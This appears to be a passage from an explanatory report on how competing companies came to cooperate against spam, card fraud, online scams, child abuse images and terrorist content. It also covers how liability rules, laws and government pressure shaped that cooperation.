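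The companies also needed a standard that everyone else could use. Microsoft and SPF's author, Meng Wong, submitted Sender ID to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that sets internet standards by consensus. Its MARID working group had a very tight schedule, with a proposal due in August.

Microsoft had applied for patents on part of Sender ID. It offered a free licence, but every developer would have to sign it with Microsoft and could not pass the rights on to anyone else. Open-source developers let anyone copy and modify their programs without further permission, so they could not accept these terms. On 2 September 2004, the Apache Software Foundation, the charity behind the widely used spam filter SpamAssassin, announced in an open letter, *Apache projects unable to deploy Sender ID*, that its projects could not use the design. Twenty days later the IETF closed MARID.

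Patents were only part of the reason the MARID working group closed. Hardie (2004) wrote in *IETF MARID Working Group to Close* that members had disagreed from the start about what senders should publish and how receivers should check it. The licensing dispute then made it harder to settle these questions on technical grounds. Experts quoted in CBS News' *Patent Spat Kills Anti-Spam Plan* disagreed about the cause. Dave Anderson, who ran the mail-software company Sendmail, thought the group could have agreed without the patent fight. John Levine, who led an anti-spam research group, blamed a lack of real-world data, and the internet pioneer Dave Crocker blamed the rush.

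The record labels had failed to agree on copy protection because each wanted to control how it sold music online. The email providers' dispute was milder because all four wanted to verify senders and a provider could use both methods at once. But a company whose patents covered the standard would have some power over every competitor that adopted it. *Sender ID Rises From the Dead, Spooky Patent and All* (Seltzer, 2004) reports that Microsoft and Wong revised Sender ID enough to satisfy AOL within weeks, but the industry had lost its chance of a quick common standard.

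### From a standard to a rule

The IETF published SPF as an experiment in 2006 and, in 2007, DKIM, which combined Yahoo's DomainKeys with a similar design from the network-equipment maker Cisco. In January 2012 a group of companies announced DMARC. The group included the email providers AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, as well as Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and PayPal, which lost money from forged mail because criminals often used their names in phishing.

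Their specification appeared in 2015, but only as an informational document that the IETF had not developed. An IETF group spent years revising it and published the new version in May 2026, as *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports. DMARC is now on the IETF's standards track, fourteen years after its launch. One of the two editors is John Levine, who had commented on MARID's collapse in 2004.

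In October 2023 Google announced rules for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses, and Yahoo supported them. The rules, described in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023), required these senders to authenticate their mail, let recipients unsubscribe with one click, and keep the share of messages that users reported as spam below a set limit. They took effect in February 2024. Google at first returned temporary errors for a small portion of the offending mail, and it planned to start rejecting some of it that April. Microsoft adopted similar authentication rules for mail to Outlook.com, Hotmail and Live addresses in May 2025, and Google tightened its enforcement that November.

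Google reported that an earlier, looser requirement had already cut the unauthenticated messages Gmail users received by 75 percent. After the 2024 rules, the number fell by another 65 percent, or 265 billion messages, according to figures that Google released during an M3AAWG meeting and that Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* relayed. These are Google's own figures, and they count unauthenticated mail rather than spam. Some of the drop must come from legitimate companies that fixed their settings, and spammers can authenticate their own domains. Gmail was already blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day in 2023, or about 5.5 trillion a year, so 265 billion is fairly small by comparison.

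### Why the rule came so late

In April 2003, a Microsoft executive said in the company's *Q&A* (2003) that he hoped people would "worry much less about spam" within 18 to 24 months. The alliance filed its lawsuits 11 months later and published its recommendations 14 months later, but Google and Yahoo took almost 21 years to enforce a common rule.

The lawsuits needed only four companies, none of which had to change its service, but authentication needed senders all over the world to change their systems. Rubinstein had explained the difficulty to Congress in 2003 when he discussed a similar plan to certify honest senders. Filter makers would not look for certificates that few senders had, and senders would not pay for certificates that few filters checked. A provider could try to force senders to comply by rejecting their mail, but its own customers would then miss receipts and newsletters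 that other providers delivered.

A large provider takes less of a risk when it imposes a rule on senders, because they need to reach its customers. In June 2004, AOL said that high-volume senders would soon have to use SPF to reach its members. By 2024 Google was in a stronger position to make such a demand. The technical dispute was over, and Yahoo was making the same demand at the same time, so senders could not treat Gmail as an exception. The providers' own filters had probably also made a common rule less urgent, since Google said that Gmail's filters stopped more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware.

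Senders moved quickly once the rule had consequences. Valimail, which sells authentication services, counted 2.5 million domains that added authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024.

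## Why was card fraud pooled before scams were?

Payment fraud is a closer test of the commercial explanation than spam, because it comes in two kinds that differ mainly in who pays. When a thief copies a card and uses it, banks, card networks and merchants bear the loss. Scam victims send the money themselves and have usually borne the loss alone. Rival card companies published a common defence against copied cards in 1996. The big online platforms, where many scams begin, signed a joint charter against scams in 2023.

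### One chip for every shop

A magnetic stripe gives a shop's terminal the same data at every purchase, so anyone who copies the stripe has a working card. A chip uses a stored secret key to compute a new code for each purchase, so a thief who records one code cannot reuse it. Extracting the key is very hard.

By the 1990s, card businesses in several countries were turning to chips because fraud was rising, according to EMVCo, which maintains today's standard. They designed their systems for domestic payments, so a card's chip might not work abroad. Europay, MasterCard and Visa wrote a common specification, EMV '96, and set up EMVCo in February 1999 to manage it. Visa and MasterCard competed for the same banks, but few shops would have bought a separate terminal for each network. The companies also owned EMVCo jointly, which avoided the kind of dispute that Microsoft's patents caused over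 email.

Criminals also stole card numbers in bulk from the computers of shops and payment processors. Each card brand had its own security rules for merchants until December 2004, when the brands merged them into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The standard covers, for example, encrypting card numbers and limiting which employees can see them. American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa then founded a council to run it (PCI Security Standards Council, *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security*, 2006). *Credit card companies form security council* (Ogg, 2006) called this the first time all five had agreed on a single framework.

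Most of the work of complying with PCI DSS fell on merchants and processors, which may be one reason the brands agreed so readily. On the five-step scale, the brands shared a standard, but each went on enforcing it through its own contracts.

American financial firms also began to share information, forming the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in 1999 to warn each other of attacks. A 1998 presidential directive had asked critical industries to create such centres, so losses were not the only trigger. In 2003 banks, internet providers and security companies formed the Anti-Phishing Working Group to collect reports of fake emails and websites. When a phisher steals a password and empties an account, an American bank usually has to refund the customer. This kind of phishing therefore belongs with card fraud, even though the customer was tricked.

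### Making the shops pay

American shops were still swiping magnetic stripes almost two decades after EMV '96. The bank that had issued a card generally paid for counterfeit purchases in shops, so a merchant who bought a chip terminal would be paying mainly to reduce the banks' losses. The banks had little reason to issue chip cards that few terminals could read.

The card networks ended the deadlock by changing who paid for fraud. According to Visa's *EMV Liability Shift*, from 1 October 2015 the loss from a counterfeit card used in a shop fell on whichever side, merchant or bank, had not adopted chips. If a criminal copied a chip card's stripe and used the copy at a stripe-only terminal, the merchant generally paid. If the terminal could read chips but the bank had not issued a chip card, the bank paid. If both sides or neither had upgraded, liability did not change.

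American Express, Discover, MasterCard and Visa all used the same date for the fraud liability shift, according to EMV Connection's *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?*, and none of them fined merchants who kept their old terminals. A sandwich shop could reasonably decide that it faced little counterfeit fraud and wait to replace its terminals.

The number of American locations accepting Visa chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in June 2019, according to Visa (2019). Over roughly the same period, the number of Visa chip cards in the country grew from 159 million to 521 million. By March 2019, counterfeit fraud had fallen 87 percent at merchants with chip terminals and 62 percent at all merchants. The second figure is the better measure of the policy because it includes shops that had not upgraded. Total in-store fraud fell by only 40 percent as a share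 of spending, probably in part because a chip does not stop a thief from using a stolen card.

The change also hurt some merchants who were trying to comply. In March 2016, about four out of five had not switched on their chip readers, mainly because of a backlog in the tests that banks required first. Some sued the card networks, saying that their fraud bills had risen sharply while they waited. Visa later temporarily barred banks from charging merchants for counterfeit purchases under $25.

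Some of the fraud moved elsewhere after Europe switched to chip cards. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, observed that losses had not fallen as predicted, because some types of fraud shrank while others grew rapidly.

### Cash machines on two sides of the Atlantic

Anderson had already compared two countries that used similar technology but assigned the losses differently. In the United States, when a customer denied making a withdrawal, a court believed the customer over the bank's experts. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed transactions unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) reported that false claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year.

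British banks denied that their cash machines could be wrong, and told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. In 1988 a Sheffield police sergeant was charged with theft and suspended for almost a year over a withdrawal on a card he had confiscated from a suspect. His colleagues cleared him by finding the woman who had used the machine next.

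The banks had little reason to fix even simple faults. Some banks printed the full account number on cash-machine receipts, so criminals could watch a customer enter her PIN, pick up the receipt she threw away, and copy the number onto a blank card. A fired technician had done this in New York several years earlier. One British bank stopped printing the full number only in 1992, after Anderson demonstrated the fraud on television.

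Anderson wrote in *Why Information Security is Hard* that customers in Norway and the Netherlands also had to prove the bank wrong. Banks in all three European countries grew careless and acted only when epidemics of fraud forced them to. American banks spent less on security, but more effectively, and suffered much less fraud. Anderson recalled in *Security Economics* (2012) that this had puzzled him until the economist Hal Varian suggested it was a case of moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else bears the cost.

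The comparison has limits. Anderson was not a neutral observer, because he was advising hundreds of customers who were suing British banks. Liability was also not the only influence. Italy had the worst card forgery, partly because its cash machines were mostly offline, which let criminals make dozens of copies of one card and use them at the same time. Still, the American rule came from a court and a regulator, not from the banks, so it probably made the banks more careful rather than resulting from care they already took.

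### Scams that earn the platform money

In an authorised push payment scam, the victim makes the transfer herself, perhaps to buy a car that does not exist or to invest with a fake adviser. The bank has traditionally owed her nothing because it followed a genuine instruction, and neither has the website where she met the fraudster. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, says about two-thirds of these scams in Britain begin on technology platforms (Computer Weekly, *UK Finance 'shocked but not surprised' by rise in fraud*, 2026).

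A platform that sells advertising may even gain from the fraud. In November 2025, Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* described internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In late 2024, Meta had projected that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods, including medical products. A narrower category, scam ads with clear signs of deceit, brought in about $7 billion a year.

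Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95 percent certain of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more for their ads, to discourage them. According to a document from early 2025, the team that vetted advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of revenue, about $135 million over six months. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads with the highest legal risk.

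Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said the true number was lower but would not provide it. He said the 0.15 percent figure was a projection rather than a hard limit, and denied that the company acted only when forced. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58 percent in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025.

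Even if the true share was half the estimate, Meta's position differed from that of a bank facing card fraud. The worked example in the opening section assumed that each firm bears some of the harm, but Meta was the firm best placed to prevent the harm and could lose revenue by doing so. The exception in Meta's own documents fits this explanation. In 2022, when Meta treated scam ads as a "low severity" problem, it told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams could upset advertisers and reduce revenue.

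### Joint promises and new laws

Platforms did begin to cooperate, usually with a new law in view.

| Date | Joint efforts | Laws and liability rules |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Online Fraud Charter (UK) | The UK's Online Safety Act becomes law |
| May 2024 | Tech Against Scams Coalition | – |
| October 2024 | Global Signal Exchange | British banks must refund most scam victims |
| February 2025 | – | Australia passes its Scams Prevention Framework |
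| November 2025 | – | EU negotiators agree on new payment rules |
| March 2026 | Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud | A bill to make platforms verify advertisers is before the US Congress |

Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, TikTok and X were among the signatories of the British charter. They agreed to nine voluntary measures within six months, including checks on new advertisers. In the UK government's *Online Fraud Charter 2023* (2023), ministers presented the charter as a way to act before the Online Safety Act took full effect.

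The table lists no law matching the Tech Against Scams Coalition. Its founders included Meta, the dating company Match Group and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which mostly did not compete. A romance scam can begin on a dating app, move to a messaging service and end with a transfer of cryptocurrency, so each company sees only part of it. The Global Signal Exchange, which Google set up with two non-profit groups, lets companies pool warning signs such as suspicious web addresses.

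Eleven companies signed the 2026 accord at a United Nations summit in Vienna. They included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the retailer Target, according to Courington's *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (2026). Meta's head of counter-fraud, Nathaniel Gleicher, said companies had previously shared information during specific investigations and would now do so regularly, according to iPhone in Canada's *Google Signs Global Pact to Combat Online Scams* (2026). That puts the accord at the second step of the scale, sharing information, with some movement towards a common standard.

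The signatories of the *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* (2026) also asked governments to protect companies that fight scams in good faith from liability and regulatory penalties. They wanted stricter checks on payment services than on communication services, which would leave more of the work to banks. American banks wanted the opposite. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Tech industry giants sign voluntary agreement to fight scams, fraud* (2026), the American Bankers Association supported the SCAM Act, a bill that would make social media companies verify advertisers' identities and remove fake ads.

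The laws divide the cost differently. Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised scams, up to £85,000 each. The sender's and the recipient's firms split the cost, and the platform where the scam began pays nothing. This gives banks a reason to delay suspicious payments and close fraudsters' accounts, but banks cannot take down scam advertisements on the platforms.

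Australia's framework allows the government to impose duties on banks, telephone companies and online platforms, with fines of around A$50 million for the worst failures. Under the EU agreement, a bank would refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as the bank. A platform that ignored a report of fraudulent content would have to compensate the bank.

Meta took such rules seriously. In 2025 it gave scams the top score in an internal risk ranking, according to a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2025) republished. Its staff calculated that liability for users' losses in Europe and Britain could cost up to $9.3 billion. They estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 percent of revenue, which would have been $7.9 billion in 2024. Liability in Europe and Britain alone could therefore cost Meta nearly as much as verifying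 every advertiser worldwide.

Rivals can also cooperate to prevent a rule. In July 2025 a Meta lobbyist described how the company had helped Hong Kong regulators draft a voluntary charter against scams and had coordinated with Google to present a "united front". The regulators relaxed a proposal that would have forced platforms to verify financial advertisers, and the lobbyist wrote that the final charter contained no new commitments. Google said it had signed voluntarily because the charter would benefit customers, and Stone denied that Meta had tried to weaken regulation.

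### Are scams simply harder to detect?

A mathematical check can detect a copied card, but a scam payment comes from the real customer, using their own phone and the right password. Scam ads can also be hard to tell from legitimate offers. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples, its staff found that only 23 percent broke its rules as written. The rest included implausible discounts and fake concert tickets. Identity checks will also miss some fraudsters, because they use AI to forge documents.

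This probably explains why no company has eliminated scams, but not why Meta did less than it could. According to the Reuters articles in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Meta calculated in 2024 that 19 percent of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9 percent in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had asked staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. But the team had roughly halved the share within months, so detection was evidently not the main obstacle.

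Taiwan provides a better test, because the law changed while the platform and its technology stayed much the same. In 2024 its regulators told Meta to verify all advertisers or pay $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits there, and it complied. Taiwan's digital ministry later reported that investment scam ads had fallen by 96 percent and ads impersonating people by 94 percent. In its tests in markets with such laws, Meta found an immediate drop in scam ads of up to 29 percent. Verification probably explains only part of the larger falls, since Taiwan had also built an AI system to scan ads and a website where citizens could report them.

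Victims also seem to have benefited. According to Mashdigi, Meta said that fake-investment fraud cases in Taiwan and the money lost to them had both fallen by more than 70 percent since August 2024. Google voluntarily began verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and had reached more than 90 percent by 2025. According to Meta's documents, Meta would need less than six weeks to verify its advertisers in any one country.

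The fines did not protect people outside Taiwan, because Meta's systems showed many of the blocked ads in other countries instead, recovering much of the lost revenue. Meta's staff warned that unless the company enforced verification globally, it would mostly be moving scams from one country to another.

The card networks' power to decide who paid for fraud may matter more than detection. Visa and MasterCard already had contracts reaching almost every bank and shop that took their cards, so they could change who paid by amending their own rules. Nobody has that power over a scam that passes through an advertising platform, a telephone company and two banks. Legal doubts and incompatible records also slowed banks in sharing data on scams. *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (Pape, 2026) reports that FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, had to clarify what banks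 could tell one another about suspected scams. Two months later, PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (2026) described a new effort to agree on what fraud data mean. In Singapore, five banks had begun pooling transaction data to spot scams by November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026).

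## What made platforms cooperate on child abuse and terrorist material?

Child abuse images and terrorist videos mostly hurt people outside the companies that host them. A platform loses little revenue to either and, unlike Meta with scam ads, gains little. If rivals cooperated only to protect their income, they would have left both problems alone. Several companies acted individually before any law required it, but they usually acted together only after somebody with power over them pressured them.

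| Joint step | What happened in the months before |
|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation, September 1996 | London police threaten to prosecute internet providers |
| Financial Coalition Against Child Pornography, March 2006 | A US senator calls in the payment industry |
| Technology Coalition, June 2006 | Congress holds hearings, and the US government asks providers to keep records of users' activity |
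| Shared database of terrorist content, December 2016 | An EU commissioner warns of legislation |
| Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, June 2017 | Terrorists attack Britain, advertisers boycott YouTube, and European leaders threaten new laws |
| Project Protect, June 2020 | The New York Times publishes an investigation, and US senators propose to reduce platforms' legal protection |
| Lantern, August 2023 | Britain and the EU prepare laws on detecting abuse material |
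| ROOST, February 2025 | British duties to remove illegal content are five weeks away |

The table makes the pattern look neater than it is. By the 2020s some legislature was always considering a bill about online platforms, so almost any announcement would have followed a threat. The earlier cases are better evidence because the threats were specific and the companies responded quickly.

### Newsgroups and the London police

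In August 1996 Chief Inspector Stephen French of Scotland Yard's vice squad wrote to many of Britain's internet providers, asking them to block 134 newsgroups, public message boards where people also posted pictures. He wanted the industry's cooperation but said the alternative was "enforcement" (Bennetto, 1996, *Police get tough on Internet's hard-core porn*). Storing child abuse images on a British computer was already a crime. Pipex, the second-largest provider, deleted a few newsgroups, but other providers protested. Stephen Dyer, the chairman of Mailbox Internet, compared his company to a telephone company and said, "We are not responsible for what goes on the Internet."

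Less than six weeks later, on 23 September, ministers welcomed a new industry body, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). According to Hansard (1996), the record of Parliament, the IWF would take reports from the public, decide whether a newsgroup carried child abuse images, and tell the provider, which would trace the person responsible and ask for the images to be removed. The police would receive the details. The IWF's *Our history* lists protecting companies from criminal liability among the industry's aims.

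Britain's share of the world's known abuse websites fell from 18 percent in 1997 to 0.2 percent in 2006, but the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) was then finding about half of them in the United States, so the fall shows that British companies removed the material, not that less of it existed. The IWF continued to rely mainly on reports from the public until June 2013, when it agreed to search for images itself. *New Proactive Approach to Seek Out Child Pornography* (Prosser, 2013) reports that this change also came after the culture secretary had summoned the big internet providers and search engines to a summit.

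### Washington in 2006

American payment companies took longer. In July 2005 Senator Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate banking committee, met them and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the non-profit clearing house for reports of child abuse in the United States. They discussed a case in which 70,000 customers had each paid $29.95 a month by card for abuse images, about $2.1 million a month in all. Eight months later the companies launched the Financial Coalition to identify the banks handling such payments and cut the sellers off. By September 2006 its members handled 87 percent of American payments by value.

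NCMEC's chief executive, Ernie Allen, told Shelby's committee that the senator had been the "catalyst" (Allen (2006), in *Combating Child Pornography by Eliminating Pornographers' Access to the Financial Payment System*). Allen had reason to flatter the chairman, but Visa also credited Shelby's leadership. The coalition aimed to eradicate the commercial trade by 2008, but the trade continued past that date. During the two-month pilot, analysts already saw signs that sites were steering buyers away from credit cards.

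The internet companies AOL, EarthLink, Microsoft, United Online and Yahoo announced the Technology Coalition on 27 June 2006. Four of them had already worked together two years earlier, when they sued spammers. The five companies planned to build a joint database of known child abuse images by the end of the year, according to CBS News' *Internet Providers To Fight Child Porn*.

Their announcement came on the day a House subcommittee began questioning internet companies, including four of the five, about child abuse online. A month earlier, the attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, had privately urged providers to keep records of customers' internet activity for two years, as JURIST's *Gonzales pressing data retention in fight against child porn* (2006) reported. Business Recorder's *US firms commit cash and know-how to protect children online* (2006) described the coalition as "an apparent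 move to sap momentum" from the hearings. The press office of the subcommittee's parent, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, called the coalition "the fruit of committee staff discussions" in *Protecting Kids from Online Predators*.

The companies had a good reason to show that voluntary action could work. AOL testified that recording the internet address behind every user session would cost it $44 million a year. The five coalition members initially pledged a total of $1 million, according to Microsoft (2006), although the committee's press office wrote that several had given $1 million each. Congress never passed a general requirement to keep such records.

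### Companies that acted alone

Several of the same companies had acted well before the hearings. Around 2003 AOL began making digital signatures of abuse images it found. If a customer tried to send a file with a matching signature, AOL blocked it and told NCMEC. Federal law already required AOL to report abuse images it found but not to look for them. AOL's lawyer John Ryan told Congress that such efforts made "good business sense" but were above all the right thing to do (Ryan (2007)). Both motives are plausible, since AOL sold its service to families and promoted its parental controls.

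Visa had started earlier. From 2002 it paid a firm to search the web every day for sites that sold abuse images and displayed the Visa logo. Banks had seven days to drop such a seller or face a fine, and Visa's public-policy chief testified that it did fine some reluctant banks (MacCarthy 2006). In 2003, at the request of a Toronto detective, Microsoft began building software that helps police forces share evidence of child abuse. By 2006 it had committed more than $5 million to the project, five times the Technology Coalition's initial fund, according to Reitinger's *Written Congressional Testimony* (2006).

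These examples suggest that companies sometimes help outsiders without a government threat. But each company acted on its own systems or helped the police directly. Yahoo could have used AOL's signatures at almost no cost to AOL, yet the big providers did not agree to pool such data until 2006. Legal uncertainty may have contributed to the delay. In *Sexual Exploitation of Children over the Internet* (2007), staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked the Department of Justice to assure companies that searching for abuse images would not expose them to prosecution for possessing or distributing them.

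### How hash matching works

AOL's signatures were an example of a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. With an ordinary hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, so a list of hashes misses any copy that somebody has resized or saved in another format. In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA to recognise altered copies. It works as follows:

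1. The software converts the picture to shades of grey and shrinks it to a standard size, so colour and resolution no longer matter.
2. It divides the picture into a grid.
3. In each part of the grid, it measures how sharply brightness changes from one side to another.
4. It combines the measurements into a list of 144 numbers, which is the picture's hash.
5. It compares this list with the hashes of known abuse images and reports a match if the numbers are close enough.

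Suppose a hash had only three numbers, and a known image had the hash 20, 120, 20. An uploaded picture has the hash 22, 117, 20. The squared differences add up to 4 + 9 + 0 = 13. For a second, unrelated upload with the hash 90, 10, 64, they add up to 4,900 + 12,100 + 1,936 = 18,936. If the company treats anything below 100 as a match, it catches the first upload and ignores the second. Raising the limit would catch copies that had been altered more heavily, but also more innocent pictures.

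PhotoDNA finds only images that somebody has already identified, but people circulate the same images for years. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the material NCMEC has received over 20 years. NCMEC's analysts check an image at least three times before adding its hash to the shared list.

A company that uses the list gives up very little. It does not have to store illegal pictures, reveal its customers or share its product plans. A music player that rejected copied songs would have lost buyers to one that played them, but a platform that deletes abuse images loses no customers it wants to keep. The list also works for a company whose rivals don't use it.

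Microsoft gave PhotoDNA to NCMEC and let other companies use it for free. Facebook adopted it in 2011. A 2008 US law strengthened the duty to report abuse images but expressly did not require companies to search for them, so Microsoft's gift is probably the best example of a company helping its rivals without a legal threat. The Technology Coalition deserves less credit; Farid has criticised it for producing no effective tool in its early years.

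### From shared lists to shared suspects

In September 2019 The New York Times published an investigation of how the industry had handled child abuse material. Technology companies had reported a record 45 million photos and videos in 2018, and Community Signal's *Building a Database of CSAM for AOL, One Image at a Time* gives the same figure. In March 2020 senators introduced the EARN IT Act, which would have made it easier to sue platforms over such material but never passed Congress. Three months after the bill was introduced, the Technology Coalition announced Project Protect, a plan to fund new tools and research, share more information and publish annual progress reports.

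Lantern came out of the same effort. It lets members, which must apply and sign a legal agreement, share information about suspected abusers as well as images. For example, after a police request, Meta ran its own investigation and shared information about the suspects, which helped the payments company Block find 18 linked Cash App accounts. Block closed and reported them. Lantern launched in August 2023 after a pilot that began in 2021, the year the British government published the first draft of its Online Safety Bill and a year before the EU proposed its own law on abuse material. Project Protect's promise to share information therefore explains Lantern at least as well as the bills do.

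Legal pressure explains ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) less well. Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and several foundations launched it in February 2025 to give away software for finding, reviewing and reporting abuse material. New British legal duties were about to take effect, but the four companies could have complied without ROOST, and free tools mainly help smaller platforms. Roblox had another reason to act, since journalists had spent much of 2024 reporting on predators who used its games to reach children.

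### What the reporting figures can't show

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and companies sent all but about 170,000 of them. Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of them accounted for more than three-quarters. By the end of the year, 78 companies were using NCMEC's list of 12.1 million hashes, although more than 2,000 had registered to make reports.

The number of reports depends heavily on how hard companies look. American law requires them to report abuse material but not to search for it, so a platform that never checks its users' files can report nothing and save the cost of reviewers. New laws also change the count. Reports of adults enticing children online rose 158 percent in 2025, and NCMEC attributes part of the increase to a 2024 law that required companies to report such cases.

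Many reports also contain little that the police can use. More than a million came from Amazon's AI division, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training its models, and none of those reports included usable information about an offender or victim. More than a tenth of all industry reports lacked enough information to show where the offence took place.

Lantern's results are even harder to interpret. The table compares figures from *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* and *Lantern transparency report 2025*, both by the Tech Coalition (formerly the Technology Coalition).

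| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies sharing information | 8 | 15 |
| Accounts that members acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |

Almost twice as many companies shared information in 2025, but the number of accounts they acted against fell by more than two-thirds. This may be partly because only 6,941 of the 983,602 items they shared that year described accounts. Most of the rest were web addresses and hashes. The coalition acknowledges that fewer items described accounts than the year before, and it wants members to share more recent information. Members also choose whether to report their results, and 26 did so in 2025. The figures therefore can't show whether abuse fell, the information became less useful, or members reported less.

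Thirty-one companies had joined Lantern by the end of 2025, and eight of them, including Adobe, Cloudflare and Zoom, were not yet contributing regularly. Some had only recently joined, so free riding may not explain every case. BSR, a consultancy the coalition hired to assess Lantern's effects on human rights, attributed differences in participation partly to limited staff and to different views about moderation.

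European privacy law has also tested the companies' commitment. In December 2020 EU privacy rules began to cover messaging services, which left companies without a clear right to scan messages for abuse. Facebook stopped scanning in Europe, but Google, Microsoft and three others said they would continue. The EU granted a temporary exemption in 2021, let it lapse in April 2026, and restored it that July. It now lasts until April 2028 (Telecompaper, *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks*). It does not cover encrypted messaging services (CP24, *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers*, 2026), where companies cannot read messages or check them against a central hash list.

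### Terrorist videos and the threat of fines

Terrorist material posed both a legal and a commercial threat to platforms, so the effects of the two can be compared. In February 2017 The Times of London reported that advertisements for well-known brands were appearing beside extremist videos on YouTube. In March the British government withdrew its advertising, and companies such as AT&T and Johnson & Johnson followed. Google quickly promised advertisers more control over where their ads appeared and hired more reviewers. It acted alone because its rivals had not lost those advertisers. Revenue at its parent company, Alphabet, still grew by more than 20 percent that year. Large advertisers later formed their own alliance, GARM, which closed in 2024.

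In December 2016, before the boycott, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. That week the EU's justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, had warned the same four companies to act faster against hate speech or face legislation. They must have planned the database before she spoke, but governments had been pressing them throughout the year.

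Terrorists then attacked Westminster, Manchester and London Bridge between March and June 2017. On 13 June the British prime minister, Theresa May, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said they would consider making platforms legally liable, including through fines, for failing to remove terrorist content. On 22 June EU leaders called on the industry to set up a forum and said they would legislate if necessary. Four days later the same four companies announced the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). The timing suggests that pressure from governments, rather than advertisers, prompted the forum. Even so, in 2018 the European Commission proposed that platforms remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order, with fines of up to 4 percent of global turnover, and the EU adopted the law in 2021.

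On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, blocking 1.2 million before anyone could see them. The companies had to add hashes for more than 800 altered versions of the video to the shared database.

Governments again reacted before the companies changed their joint arrangements. Within three weeks Australia passed a law allowing fines of up to 10 percent of a platform's turnover. In May Macron and New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, persuaded governments and companies to sign the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments. That September the companies announced that GIFCT would become an independent organisation with its own staff. They also adopted a protocol for alerting one another when an attacker broadcasts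 violence, which moved the forum from sharing information towards a common standard.

### The "content cartel" criticism

Almost every country bans sexual images of children, but governments disagree about who is a terrorist, and a journalist and a recruiter may show the same video. GIFCT's founders initially limited their database mainly to groups on a United Nations sanctions list, which left out many white supremacists, including the Christchurch gunman. GIFCT later added other material, such as attackers' manifestos.

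In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2020) argued that such cooperation could give a few companies joint control over what people may say online, and warned that cartels of platforms could be "just as problematic as an unaccountable monopoly". She accepted the case for cooperating on child abuse images but worried about how easily companies extended it to terrorism, election interference and other categories with less clear limits. If one company wrongly adds a video to a shared database, several others may remove it, and the person who posted it may never learn why. NCMEC's analysts check its list, but outsiders could not inspect GIFCT's list.

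Defenders of the databases mainly argue that a match does not oblige a member to delete anything, because each applies its own rules, and that without shared tools a small platform would struggle to find material that larger ones had already removed. Douek did not want to end cooperation either, and in the second half of her argument she asked how openness and independent oversight could make it acceptable. A review in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend one another's work, praised her careful treatment of the trade-off. GIFCT has since published more about its database and commissioned its own human-rights assessment from BSR.

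The same concern is greater with Lantern because members share information about people. BSR warned that a user could wrongly lose access to several services at once, and that the other companies would see less of the context than the one that first raised the suspicion. The Tech Coalition responds that Lantern does not ban anyone automatically, and that members must first investigate and find a violation of their own rules.

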